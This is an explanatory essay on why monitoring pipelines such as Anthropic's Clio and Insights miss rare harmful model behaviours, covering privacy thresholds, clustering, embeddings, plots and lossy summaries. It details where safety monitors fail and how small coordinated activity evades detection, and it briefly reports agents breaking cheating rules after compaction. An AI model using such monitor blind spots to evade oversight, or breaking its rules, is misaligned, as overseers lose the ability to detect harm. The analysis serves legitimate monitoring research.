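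When a study sorts conversations into fixed categories, a researcher can sometimes infer the size of a withheld group from the groups that are reported. In Anthropic's example, Insights reports that 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, although Insights has withheld that count. A researcher could similarly infer that one conversation contained dangerous advice if a study had a category for it, but would not learn what the advice was. Open-ended clusters don't allow this inference, because the researcher has no complete list of categories to check against.

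### Runs without the minimums

Anthropic can look at smaller groups than outside researchers can. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety runs of Clio omit both the minimum group sizes and the check of finished labels. Only a small number of authorized staff have access to the results, and they can trace them to individual accounts and take action against those accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* also describes the safety system as a different version of Clio.

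If the 20 harmful transcripts formed their own cluster, Anthropic's safety staff could find it even though an outside researcher could not. But removing the reporting threshold doesn't help staff find transcripts that *k*-means has spread among other clusters. Staff are more likely to find those if they filter conversations before clustering, which requires knowing roughly what to look for.

Tamkin and colleagues keep Clio's number of clusters secret because someone who knew it could work out how much coordinated activity would probably escape detection as a distinct cluster. Some campaigns are therefore too small for Clio to separate, even without a reporting threshold. They also warn that Clio misses rare patterns and acknowledge that it can't prove a behavior is absent.

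### What 94% accuracy measures

Clio's 94% accuracy on synthetic transcripts may not answer these concerns, because the test measured accuracy on 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Tamkin and colleagues chose the categories and had a model generate narrower subjects and conversations within each. Clio summarized the conversations, grouped them into small clusters, and assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories, which the researchers had supplied.

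The score therefore measures how often a conversation ended up in the right broad category. Clio could put a question about one unusual investment in a cluster about retirement savings and still be marked correct, because both belong under financial planning. The test also supplied the 20 categories, so Clio didn't have to discover them. When Clio was run separately without these categories, Tamkin and colleagues judged the results sensible, but some clusters were too broad. For example, Clio put many questions about geopolitics under a label about explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems.

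Even a stricter test would say little about rare behaviors if it reported only overall accuracy, which is a weighted average:

accuracy = Σ *w*ᵢ *r*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is category *i*'s share of the data and *r*ᵢ is Clio's recall for that category. Suppose one category held 0.1% of the data, or about 19 of the 19,476 transcripts. Overall accuracy would be only 0.1 percentage points lower if Clio got all 19 wrong than if it got all 19 right.

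An average that counts every category equally would be more sensitive to failure on a small category. If Clio had 94% recall on 20 large categories and 0% on a small one, this average would be 89.5%. Tamkin and colleagues report such averages, between 0.93 and 0.96 depending on the language, but only for the 20 large categories.

Clio was less accurate on harmful subjects, scoring 84% on a second synthetic set of 19,488 concerning conversations in 18 categories. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which may also have lowered the quality of the test data. They also manually reviewed 5,904 real cluster assignments and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Twenty misplaced cases among 100,000 would barely change that figure.

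The published accuracy figures also cover only questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic asks researchers not to cite them for clusters that describe how the model behaved. Giving dangerous medical advice is a model behavior, so the 94% figure would not apply to our case even if the behavior were common.

### What privacy costs in detail

Small clusters matter little for questions about common uses. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) matched whole Clio clusters to occupational tasks, then compared the results with an analysis of individual conversations. The results were similar for many questions, including how much different occupations use AI. This is expected because dropping small clusters has a limited effect on the shares of large categories. If a pipeline drops clusters that together hold 2% of conversations, a category that really makes up 10% will appear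 to make up between 8.2% and 10.2% of the rest, but a behavior that occurs in 0.02% of conversations could vanish.

Privacy protections also make some research possible. In the pilot, outsiders received results from private conversations that Anthropic would not have let them read. Losing the smallest clusters seems a reasonable tradeoff for a study of how people use AI at work.

Stricter privacy costs much more. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, liken Clio's protection loosely to *k*-anonymity, under which each person in a data set must be indistinguishable from at least *k* − 1 others. They built a pipeline with a stronger mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. If *x* and *x*′ are two collections that differ by one conversation, the pipeline *M* must satisfy

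Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

for every set of possible results *E*. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding one conversation can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. The pipeline therefore can't reliably produce a label that depends on a single conversation.

Liu and colleagues compared their pipeline with a simplified version of Clio on public chatbot conversations. As they moved from the weakest to the strongest privacy setting, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of the simplified Clio's topics that their pipeline captured fell from 72% to 8%. Even the first step up from the weakest setting reduced the number of clusters by 11% but topic coverage by 36%. They suspect that the method systematically excludes some types of conversation, but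 they couldn't determine which types from their evaluation.

The size threshold was probably not the main cause. The pipeline adds random noise to each cluster's size before checking it against the threshold, but at the setting Liu and colleagues used, the noise has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 conversations. They attribute much of the loss to their private version of *k*-means, which found fewer usable centers as the privacy guarantee got stricter, and they think other algorithms might do better. The results therefore show how much was lost with one early method, which may be more than privacy requires.

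The scores for summary quality did not reflect the lost topics. At the strongest setting, a judge model still preferred the private summary to the simplified Clio's in 64% of comparisons. The judge compared how well each summary described a given conversation, so the private summaries could score well even if most topics were lost.

Researchers dispute whether Clio's looser approach protects users well enough. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that minimum group sizes and automated label checks are insufficient, and that Anthropic's August 2026 privacy test doesn't settle the matter. If they are right, published data may need stronger protection, which would remove still more detail. Anthropic could keep studying small groups in its restricted safety runs, but outside researchers would have even less evidence to check its reports about rare behaviors.

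## How do embeddings hide a rare behavior?

The calculations for *k*-means and HDBSCAN assumed that the 20 harmful transcripts lie close together. That depends on the embedding model, which determines how similar any two texts are before clustering starts. If similarity mostly reflects subject matter, and the 20 users asked about 20 different subjects, the transcripts will not form a group at any minimum cluster size or number of clusters.

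### Subject matter outweighs behavior

In a simple model, each embedding is the sum of two parts at right angles to each other: a subject part *s* and a behavior part *b*. The squared distance between two transcripts is then

‖*s*₁ − *s*₂‖² + ‖*b*₁ − *b*₂‖².

Suppose that embeddings of transcripts on different subjects lie 1 apart, and that telling a user to stop a medicine moves an embedding by 0.2. The harmful meal-plan transcript is then 0.2 from a harmless meal plan and 1 from a harmful transcript about marathon training. It is 1.02 from a harmless transcript about marathon training, so sharing the behavior brings two transcripts only 2% closer. The harmful transcripts would be one another's nearest neighbors only if the behavior moved an embedding by more than 1, which is five times the assumed 0.2.

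The behavior is still present in these embeddings, since it moves all 20 in the same direction. A researcher who already had examples could train a classifier to detect that direction. A clustering algorithm has no examples, so it groups the outputs by their larger differences in subject.

Pang-Naylor, Manivasagan and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Clustering with LLM-driven Embeddings*, measured how strongly ordinary embeddings favor subject matter. They used three public data sets in which every text belongs to two unrelated sets of categories:

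- 1,000 customer-support messages, sorted by topic and by tone (positive or rude)
- 414 programming questions from Stack Overflow, sorted by programming language and by intent, such as debugging
- 10,318 Reddit posts, sorted by forum and by type of comment, such as elaboration or appreciation

They embedded the texts with NV-Embed, a model that accepts instructions, and clustered them with *k*-means, setting the number of clusters to the true number of categories. They repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds. Their main score, the V-measure, combines homogeneity *h* (how far each cluster contains a single category) with completeness *c* (how far each category stays in a single cluster):

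*V* = 2*hc*/(*h* + *c*)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the clusters carry no information about the categories. Without any guidance, the customer-support clusters scored 0.81 for topic and 0.00 for tone. The clusters did not separate rude messages from the others, even though about half of the messages were rude and a reader would notice the difference immediately.

### Telling the model what to compare

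Pang-Naylor and colleagues then tried to make the embeddings reflect the neglected categories. In one method, they put an instruction before each text, such as a request to identify its tone. In two others, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) rewrote each text before embedding, either keeping only what was relevant to the neglected categories or removing what was relevant to the dominant ones. The table gives the V-measures. Its last row is for a language model that was given the categories in advance and classified the texts directly.

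| Method | Support: topic | Support: tone | Stack Overflow: language | Stack Overflow: intent | Reddit: forum | Reddit: comment type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Instruction | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Instruction listing the categories | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Rewrite, keeping the neglected aspect | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
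| Rewrite, removing the dominant aspect | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Direct classification | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

The instruction worked very well for tone, somewhat for Reddit and hardly at all for Stack Overflow. Listing the categories improved the result only for tone, which is encouraging for someone looking for unknown behaviors. They can't list the behaviors, but they can ask for texts to be grouped by, say, what the assistant advised.

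The clusters that captured tone lost nearly all information about topic, so a researcher who wants both has to cluster the collection twice. A behavior defined by something else, such as whether the assistant told the truth, might not show up in either set of clusters.

Only the removal method made much difference to intent on Stack Overflow, where every post is full of programming terms. It also seems the most natural choice when the behavior is unknown, because a researcher usually knows which subjects dominate the collection. However, removing the subject can also remove the details that show an output is harmful. "Stop taking your blood-pressure tablet" and "stop adding salt" may become the same sentence once the rewriting model removes the medical and dietary details.

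An instruction also requires an embedding model that can follow it. When Pang-Naylor and colleagues put the tone instruction in front of texts for SBERT, a lighter model that isn't trained to follow instructions, the score for tone stayed at 0.00 and the score for topic fell from 0.80 to 0.61. SBERT embeds the instruction as ordinary text. Rewriting the texts still raised the tone score to as much as 0.58, but it needs a model call for every text. At the prices Pang-Naylor and colleagues list, rewriting 100 million tokens of conversation would cost $80 for input and up to $320 for output.

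The experiments don't show whether these methods would place examples of a rare behavior close together. At a prevalence of 1 in 5,000, even the Reddit data set would contain only two cases. Even if 20 such transcripts were placed close together, *k*-means could still absorb them into a larger cluster.

### Raw text or an answer to a question?

Summarizing each transcript by answering a specific question also changes which transcripts count as similar. If a model answers "What did the assistant tell the user to do about medical treatment?" for each transcript, the 20 answers should be nearly identical, whatever else the conversations were about. With Clio's question about the user's overall request, the same 20 transcripts would be scattered. Embedding the raw text doesn't require a question, but similarity then depends on the embedding model, which will usually group transcripts by subject.

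*Answer is All You Need* (2024) trains an embedding model to represent a text by the answer to a user's question, so that one collection can be clustered differently for different questions. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) instead has a language model summarize texts according to the user's instruction, then embeds the summaries with a general-purpose model and clusters them with *k*-means++. To save money, it builds its categories from a random sample, which held 3,000 texts in the experiments. A sample of that size from the running example would have a 45% chance of containing at least one harmful transcript, so even with the right instruction, the categories would often be built from harmless transcripts alone.

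### How a long transcript dilutes a short remark

Length can hide a behavior too. Many embedding models compute a vector for each token and average the vectors. If *m* of a transcript's *n* tokens are unusual, with mean *u*, and the other tokens have mean *r*, the embedding is

((*n* − *m*)*r* + *mu*)/*n* = *r* + (*m*/*n*)(*u* − *r*).

Suppose the advice to stop the tablet takes up 50 tokens of a 10,000-token transcript. Then *m*/*n* is 0.005, so the advice moves the average by 0.5% of the difference between the unusual tokens and the rest. If another 500 tokens discuss fish in one meal plan and pasta in another, and those tokens differ by the same amount, they move the two averages apart by 5% of that difference. Because *k*-means uses squared distances, the choice between fish and pasta counts 100 times as much as the harmful advice.

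Real embedding models don't follow this formula exactly. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each token's vector reflects the text around it, so one alarming sentence can affect the vectors of many other tokens. Some models use a single token's vector or a weighted average instead of a plain average. A short remark can therefore count for more than 0.5%, or for less if the model has learned to focus on the main topic. A researcher can measure the effect by embedding a few transcripts with and without a planted sentence, then comparing the shift with the usual distance between two transcripts on the same subject.

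Truncation is worse than dilution because it removes the remark completely. Every embedding model has a maximum input length, and some software cuts off the excess without warning. If each transcript is 10,000 tokens long and the advice is equally likely to appear anywhere in it, a 512-token limit keeps the advice in about one of the 20 cases, and an 8,000-token limit keeps it in about 16. But if the advice always comes in the last quarter of the transcript, the 8,000-token limit keeps it in only about four cases. The embeddings of the other 16 are the same as if the assistant had stopped before giving the advice.

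### Whole transcripts or single actions?

One way to address this is to embed smaller pieces, such as single replies or actions, as Hodoscope does for agents. The table shows how much 50 unusual tokens contribute to the average in the simple model.

| Unit embedded | Tokens | Share from the unusual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| One long reply | 500 | 10% |
| One short action | 100 | 50% |

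The gain for clustering is smaller than these figures suggest. Splitting each of 100,000 transcripts into 20 replies gives two million pieces, of which 20 are harmful, so the prevalence falls to 1 in 100,000. The harmful pieces are 20 times as far from the rest, but by the earlier formula for *k*-means, the distance a small group needs to get its own center also grows, by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, because the bulk is 20 times as large. If the number of clusters in the bulk stays the same, the net gain is at most a factor of about 4.5. Shorter texts also vary more. If their tokens varied independently, the spread σ would grow by the same factor and cancel the gain. In practice, the tokens of one transcript share a subject, so σ should grow less and splitting should still help.

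Splitting outputs into small pieces can also separate a behavior from the context that reveals it. An agent might read a file of passwords in one action and send a message to an outside address in another. Each action may look routine, and the leak is visible only when the two are seen together. Similarly, "You can stop taking it now" is harmless if "it" is a finished course of antibiotics but dangerous if "it" is insulin. A researcher can keep some surrounding text with each piece, but every added token reduces the remark's influence on the embedding, so it makes sense to embed a collection in pieces of more than one size.

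### What a two-dimensional plot can hide

Researchers often look at embeddings on a flat plot, which reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. The oldest common method, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps the directions along which the data vary most. If a fraction *p* of the outputs lies at distance *d* from the rest, it adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance along the direction that separates them. To add as much variance as ordinary outputs have along a direction with standard deviation σ, our 20 transcripts would have to lie about 71σ away. A PCA plot would therefore almost certainly leave out the direction that sets them apart.

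UMAP and t-SNE try to preserve neighborhoods instead. For each output *i*, t-SNE turns the distances *d*ᵢⱼ to the other outputs into probabilities:

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

t-SNE then arranges the points on the plane so that their closeness matches these probabilities as well as possible. The analyst sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbors each output should have, and t-SNE adjusts each σᵢ to match it.

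We therefore can't judge the strength of a cluster from the plot. Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the probabilities, because the numerator and every term of the denominator shrink by the same factor. Suppose outputs are 1 apart within a group and 2 apart between groups. Adding 100 to the squared distances makes them 10.05 and 10.20 apart, a difference of only 1.5%, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same plot. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that a plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. The paper also constructs such data to match the plot of a real genetic data set of 2,638 cells, and the two plots are nearly indistinguishable.

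A t-SNE plot can hide small groups. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can never draw one point far from all the others, however extreme it is in the original data. In their experiments, t-SNE often placed distant outliers inside the clusters of ordinary points. Adding a single point could also make two clear clusters disappear from the plot.

A perplexity of 30, a common choice, also creates a problem for a group of 20 harmful transcripts. Each has only 19 others in its group, so t-SNE must widen σᵢ until some ordinary transcripts count as neighbors too. This may pull the group toward ordinary transcripts on the plot, even if it is well separated in the original space.

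*Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites warnings that the sizes and relative positions of clusters in UMAP and t-SNE plots need not reflect the original space. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports earlier findings that UMAP and t-SNE are the most suitable techniques for identifying clusters and that PCA is unsuitable, although researchers commonly misread the distances between clusters. A small, isolated cluster on a UMAP plot is a good reason to read the outputs in it, but not seeing one is weak evidence that no group exists. Some tools, such as BERTopic, cluster the reduced embeddings, so the distortion affects the clusters as well as the plot.

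### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its long tail

A dispute over how repetitive language models are shows how much a plot can leave out. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each write 50 responses to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". They embedded the 1,250 responses, reduced them to two dimensions with PCA and described two clusters, a larger one centered on time as a river and a smaller one on time as a weaver.

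A September 2026 reanalysis disputes the description. It used 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared, from 43 of the more than 70 models in their wider study. These 43 are not the same set as the 25 models in the plot. In these responses, two dimensions captured only 18% to 19% of the variance, and it took more than 150 dimensions to capture 90%.

Clustering the embeddings in more dimensions gave very different numbers of clusters. A mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups, produced 42 or 44 clusters depending on the number of dimensions. HDBSCAN found five, and a method based on a graph of nearest neighbors suggested four. With coarser settings, HDBSCAN and the graph method each returned two. These counts depend too heavily on the method to show how many ideas the responses contain.

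The reanalysis therefore also used a test without embeddings. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read the responses and recorded everything that each one compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the responses, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Claude found 144 different comparisons, or 78 after excluding one of the 43 models, which had often answered with a list of metaphors. The responses had one dominant idea and a long tail of rarer ones, including weaving, rather than the two main ideas the plot had suggested.

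A single language model produced these categories at one level of detail, and another reader might merge or split some of them. But a separate instance of the model labeled 100 of the responses without seeing the categories, and in 96 of them its main comparison matched one already recorded.

The long tail is consistent with the broader claim of Jiang and colleagues that models repeat themselves and one another, since a river in nine out of ten responses is still strong repetition. They also found identical wording across models, such as a motto for a social media page that two Qwen models both wrote. They acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple and that embedding similarity may not capture all creative variation.

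The two sides disagree more about how to interpret the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. When one model answered the same prompt 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. By comparison, responses to unrelated prompts typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

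According to the reanalysis, two responses to the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even if they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Sharing a prompt therefore accounts for most of the similarity, just as sharing a subject did in the model of meal plans and marathons. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither side collected a usable set of human responses, so it is unclear whether people would choose the river less often.

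Like overall accuracy, an average similarity score barely changes when a few transcripts contain a rare behavior. If every pair that includes one of the 20 harmful transcripts scored 0.3 lower, the average for the collection would fall by about 0.0001.

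## What do language models leave out when they summarize and label?

Clio and similar pipelines embed and label model-written summaries, so no later step can detect a behavior that a summary omits. A length limit forces the model to leave things out. Salience bias is its tendency to keep what it treats as important, which is often whatever is frequent, comes early in the text or is normal for that kind of document. This bias makes a summary more likely to omit the remark about the blood-pressure tablet, which is one sentence in a long transcript, comes after the meal plan and is unexpected among recipes.

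Summaries sometimes keep rare details, though. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, then checked which facts remained at each length. For abstracts of clinical trials, even the 10-word summaries usually named the condition being treated, while the study design appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts covered adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts consistently kept some of that information. The models seem to have learned that side effects matter in a trial, but they may not treat a stray remark in a meal plan as important. The 26% figure is also 1,300 times the prevalence in our running example. The study used abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts, but no model outputs.

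Researchers can't rely on a summarizer to tell them what it will drop. In the paper, models rated the importance of each kind of information, but their ratings didn't match what they kept in their summaries. The summaries also matched experts' ratings only weakly. Rerunning the same summarizer doesn't help much either, because repeated runs mostly kept and dropped the same facts.

### How 20 cases become half a case

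Suppose one model summarizes each of the 100,000 transcripts, a second condenses those summaries in batches of 100, and a third writes a final report from the batch summaries. Suppose also that each stage keeps the bad advice 30% of the time. The 20 cases then become 6 after the first stage, 1.8 after the second, and about 0.5 after the third. In general, *m* cases become *m* · *r*₁ · *r*₂ · *r*₃, where each *r* is the share that one stage keeps.

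| Share kept at each stage | Cases in transcript summaries | Cases in batch summaries | Cases in final report | Chance that the report mentions at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 30% | 6 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 93% |
| 80% | 16 | 12.8 | 10.2 | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that each case survives independently of the others, which is probably too optimistic. If the first model answers only a question about the user's request, it may omit the advice from all 20 summaries at once. The batch stage may also keep a much smaller share of cases than the first, because it fits 100 transcripts into one summary and only one of those transcripts contains the advice. If that stage keeps 5% of cases and the other two each keep 30%, the final report will contain 0.09 cases on average.

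*KVMem* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, argues that no later stage can recover the cases that a summary leaves out. Because a summary is shorter than its source, two different histories can have the same summary. Suppose one meal-plan transcript contains a harmful remark and another doesn't, but both are summarized as "user wanted a week of low-salt meals". A model that reads only the summaries can't tell the two transcripts apart. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that repeated summarizing can only discard more information, since each round starts from the output of the last.

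### Evidence from agent transcripts

Agents on long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software running the agent has a model summarize the work so far, then replaces the original text with the summary. This is called compaction, and researchers can use it as a natural test of what summaries lose.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on two tasks that required them to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The first message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After compaction, a rule stayed in the agent's context only if the summary restated it. The researchers used a judge model to check the summaries for the rules. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about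 two after the tenth. The number of missing rules differed a lot between models.

The losses slowed over time. If every compaction had dropped a third of the remaining rules, an average of only about 0.05 of the three rules would have been left after ten rounds, but about one was. Perhaps a rule that survives the first few summaries is fairly safe afterward, or perhaps some models drop the rules early and others reliably keep them. Either way, assuming a constant loss rate, like the 30% in our calculation, can exaggerate the losses from later stages.

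The summaries also lost some kinds of instructions more often than others. In real coding sessions between users and agents, Salle and colleagues found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent needs the description of a program to finish it, so a summary meant to help the agent should keep that description. Summaries for auditors serve a different purpose, so the same figures may not apply. But like the tablet remark, a rule stated once is not repeated anywhere else in the transcript.

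*Governance Decay* (2026) measured what agents did after losing such rules. The violation rate rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. In tests that paired different summarizers with different agents, the rate depended on which model wrote the summary, although each pairing had only 15 runs. The rate also varied with the compaction method. It was 26% with ordinary model-written summaries, 36% with summaries built up in layers, and 0% with a method that kept the oldest turn in full. Keeping the oldest turn works for a policy stated at the start, but a researcher looking for an unknown behavior doesn't know which turn to keep.

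### Evidence from opinions, reviews and news

Other experiments use what people wrote or said. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life, all from people in the United States. Language models summarized each set, and a judge model trained for the task scored from 0 to 1 how well a summary represented each opinion.

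In the paper, opinions from people who believed that most of the country disagreed with them scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The 10% of opinions with the most unusual embeddings for their group also scored lower, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen opinions, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the smaller size of the minority groups probably doesn't explain the gaps.

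The two methods picked out mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap, which suggests that summaries underrepresent more than one kind of minority. But the gaps are small, and the judge's scores correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (about 0.48). An opinion group that makes up a tenth of a collection is 500 times as common as our harmful advice, so for very rare cases the experiment is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size.

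Evidence is mixed on whether the position of material in the source affects how well a summary reflects it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries of product reviews and news interviews were slightly more similar to the beginning of the source (average similarity 0.828 to 0.860) than to the middle (0.822 to 0.842) or the end (0.820 to 0.840). *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers sorted tweets by dialect and the summaries could favor whichever group came first. The deliberation study, however, found that changing the order of the opinions had no meaningful effect.

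Summarizing each part of a long text separately might make a model less likely to overlook the middle. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to correct position bias this way had varying success. The method also adds another step where a model can drop details. Shuffling the transcripts between runs takes less work and would at least stop the same ones from always falling in the middle of a batch.

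### What the prompt allows

Salience bias also depends on the instructions a model is given. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a model describe why other models failed on benchmark questions, then sort the descriptions into categories. When describing a failed answer, the model identifies only the first major error. If an answer miscounts the calories in a meal and then tells the user to stop a medicine, the model may report only the miscount.

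The category prompt narrows the results further. The model receives short error labels with their counts, and by default it may create at most 25 categories. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues forbid vague categories such as "Other" or "Miscellaneous" and tell the model that it "can ignore low quality or ambiguous data points". They provide a "Hard to Analyze" category for unclear errors, but a clear error that occurs once must share a category with more common errors or go uncategorized. A later prompt allows "Other", but only for assigning errors after the categories are fixed.

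These rules are sensible for a short list of common failures. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that their categories covered 95.2% of 7,049 failed answers. The smallest of the 17 published categories held 0.7% of the errors. A behavior with our prevalence of 1 in 5,000 would be 35 times rarer than that, and would occur only about 1.4 times among those answers. Human annotators had earlier sorted GPT-4o's errors on one of the benchmarks and put 10% of them under "Other". When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran their method on that benchmark, it produced five categories and no "Other", so nothing marked those errors as a poor fit.

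In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on that makes a language model describe behaviors it learned during training. Because the descriptions are noisy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first reads them in chunks of ten, groups similar ones, and keeps up to two specific descriptions that fit no group.

If we processed our 100,000 transcripts in random chunks of ten, there would be a 98% chance that no two of the 20 harmful ones fell in the same chunk. Each would then have no similar case in its chunk, so it would be kept only if it got one of those two places for ungrouped items.

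The next prompt removes much of this protection by instructing the model to look for patterns that recur across chunks and to treat low counts, or an appearance in only one chunk, as signs of noise. This rule suits Shenoy and colleagues because they want to find one model's main behavior and many of the self-reports are false. For someone looking for isolated cases, it would remove a true finding that remained in only one chunk.

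A recurring prediction can also be false. The prompt requires exactly five predictions, and in an example from a model trained to comply with encrypted harmful requests, the first was that the model downplays medical emergencies, which Shenoy and colleagues identify as a common hallucination of their add-on. The second, that the model complies with requests uncritically, was correct.

A prompt can also specify which details to keep. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which looks for the causes of agent failures, has a model shorten each step of a run to three lengths. It instructs the model to preserve constraints and plans at every length and to keep more when in doubt. Researchers could add other details to such a list, such as medical advice, but only those they think of in advance.

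### When labels exaggerate

Summaries and labels can also make conversations look worse than they are. In its 2026 guidance for readers of Insights clusters, Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to criticize every conversation, Claude will find something to criticize in all of them. A large collection of ordinary conversations then appears as clusters of problems. In an example Anthropic invented, a question asks about each user's attitude to running, and Claude might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because reading suggests a preference for sitting still.

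In the labeling prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude that clusters which clearly describe harmful behavior are "slightly preferred", to help bring real harms to light. Anthropic acknowledges that this favors recall over precision, and that Claude's tendency to name minor issues can magnify the effect. Claude may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore recommends against using these clusters to estimate how common a harm is.

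The same pipeline can omit some things and exaggerate others because choosing what to mention is a separate step from choosing how to describe it. A summarizing model may leave the tablet remark out of 14 summaries and describe it accurately in the other six, while a labeling model gives an alarming name to a cluster of harmless questions about side effects.

The same label can lead one reader to overestimate a rare behavior and another to miss it. Suppose a model is asked a question about each transcript that presumes a problem, and its answers put all 20 harmful transcripts in a cluster of 1,000 labeled "dangerous medical advice". The other 980 contain only ordinary information without a warning to see a doctor. Someone who trusts the label will overestimate the number of dangerous cases by a factor of 50. Someone who checks ten transcripts at random has an 82% chance of seeing only harmless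 ones, and may dismiss the label as an exaggeration. The cluster is still useful, since harmful transcripts are 100 times as common in it as in the whole collection, but a researcher has to read many more than ten transcripts to find them reliably.

### Do the usual fixes work?

A common fix is to require an "unusual items" field in every batch summary. Suppose each of the 1,000 batch summaries lists two items, the transcript summaries mention the bad advice in all 20 cases, and 80% of those cases are listed in the field. The researcher would get 2,000 items, 16 of them harmful. Harmful cases would be 40 times as common in this list as in the original data, but reading it at 30 seconds per item would take almost 17 hours. If the transcript summaries mention the advice in only 30% of cases, about five cases will reach the list.

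The field works best if the items go straight to a person or to a separate check, because another round of summarizing could drop them again. The model should also be able to leave the field empty. If it must name two unusual items in every batch, it will name two even when all 100 transcripts are routine, and it will leave out three when a batch contains five. None of the experiments above measured how many rare behaviors such a field recovers, so the 80% is an assumption.

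A "nothing notable" option addresses the forced answers. Anthropic recommends either offering one or using a separate classifier to select conversations before clustering. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues similarly let their model leave the answer empty if it finds no error. Without this option, asking the model about problems in our collection would produce 100,000 reported problems. If the option reduced false reports to 1% of the harmless transcripts, there would be about 1,000, plus up to 20 true ones. But the option also makes it easier for the model to pass over a brief piece of bad advice in an otherwise good meal plan. Anthropic gives no figures for either effect. A researcher can estimate them by adding transcripts with known bad advice and counting how many the model marks as unremarkable.

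Quoted evidence helps mainly against exaggeration. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ask for a supporting quotation with each judgment of a failed answer, and a simple program could check that the quotation appears in the transcript. A genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim, so someone has to read it. For example, the sentence quoted for the label "uncredentialed legal advice" might only explain a deadline. Quotations are harder to use in a privacy-preserving system like Insights, where outside researchers may not see the conversations.

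Checking a summary's claims against the source can prevent harmful errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed agent runs back to the action that caused each failure, and in 29 of them the agent had acted on a specific entry in a summary. The paper's remedy retrieves evidence for each entry from the original history and removes entries that the evidence doesn't support. It can't restore a missing entry because it checks only entries already in the summary. *ARC* (2025) tested summaries of legal opinions and scientific articles and found that every model's summaries covered the main arguments incompletely. It concluded that, beyond hallucination, coverage is the central challenge.

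The choice of examples affects cluster labels. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) describes a cluster of three questions, two about booking train tickets and one about canceling a ticket for a refund. The generated summary, "Questions about booking train tickets," left out the cancellation. The paper suggests choosing more varied examples and allowing a short list of subtopics, such as "booking and cancelling train tickets", but describes these changes as likely to solve only part of the problem.

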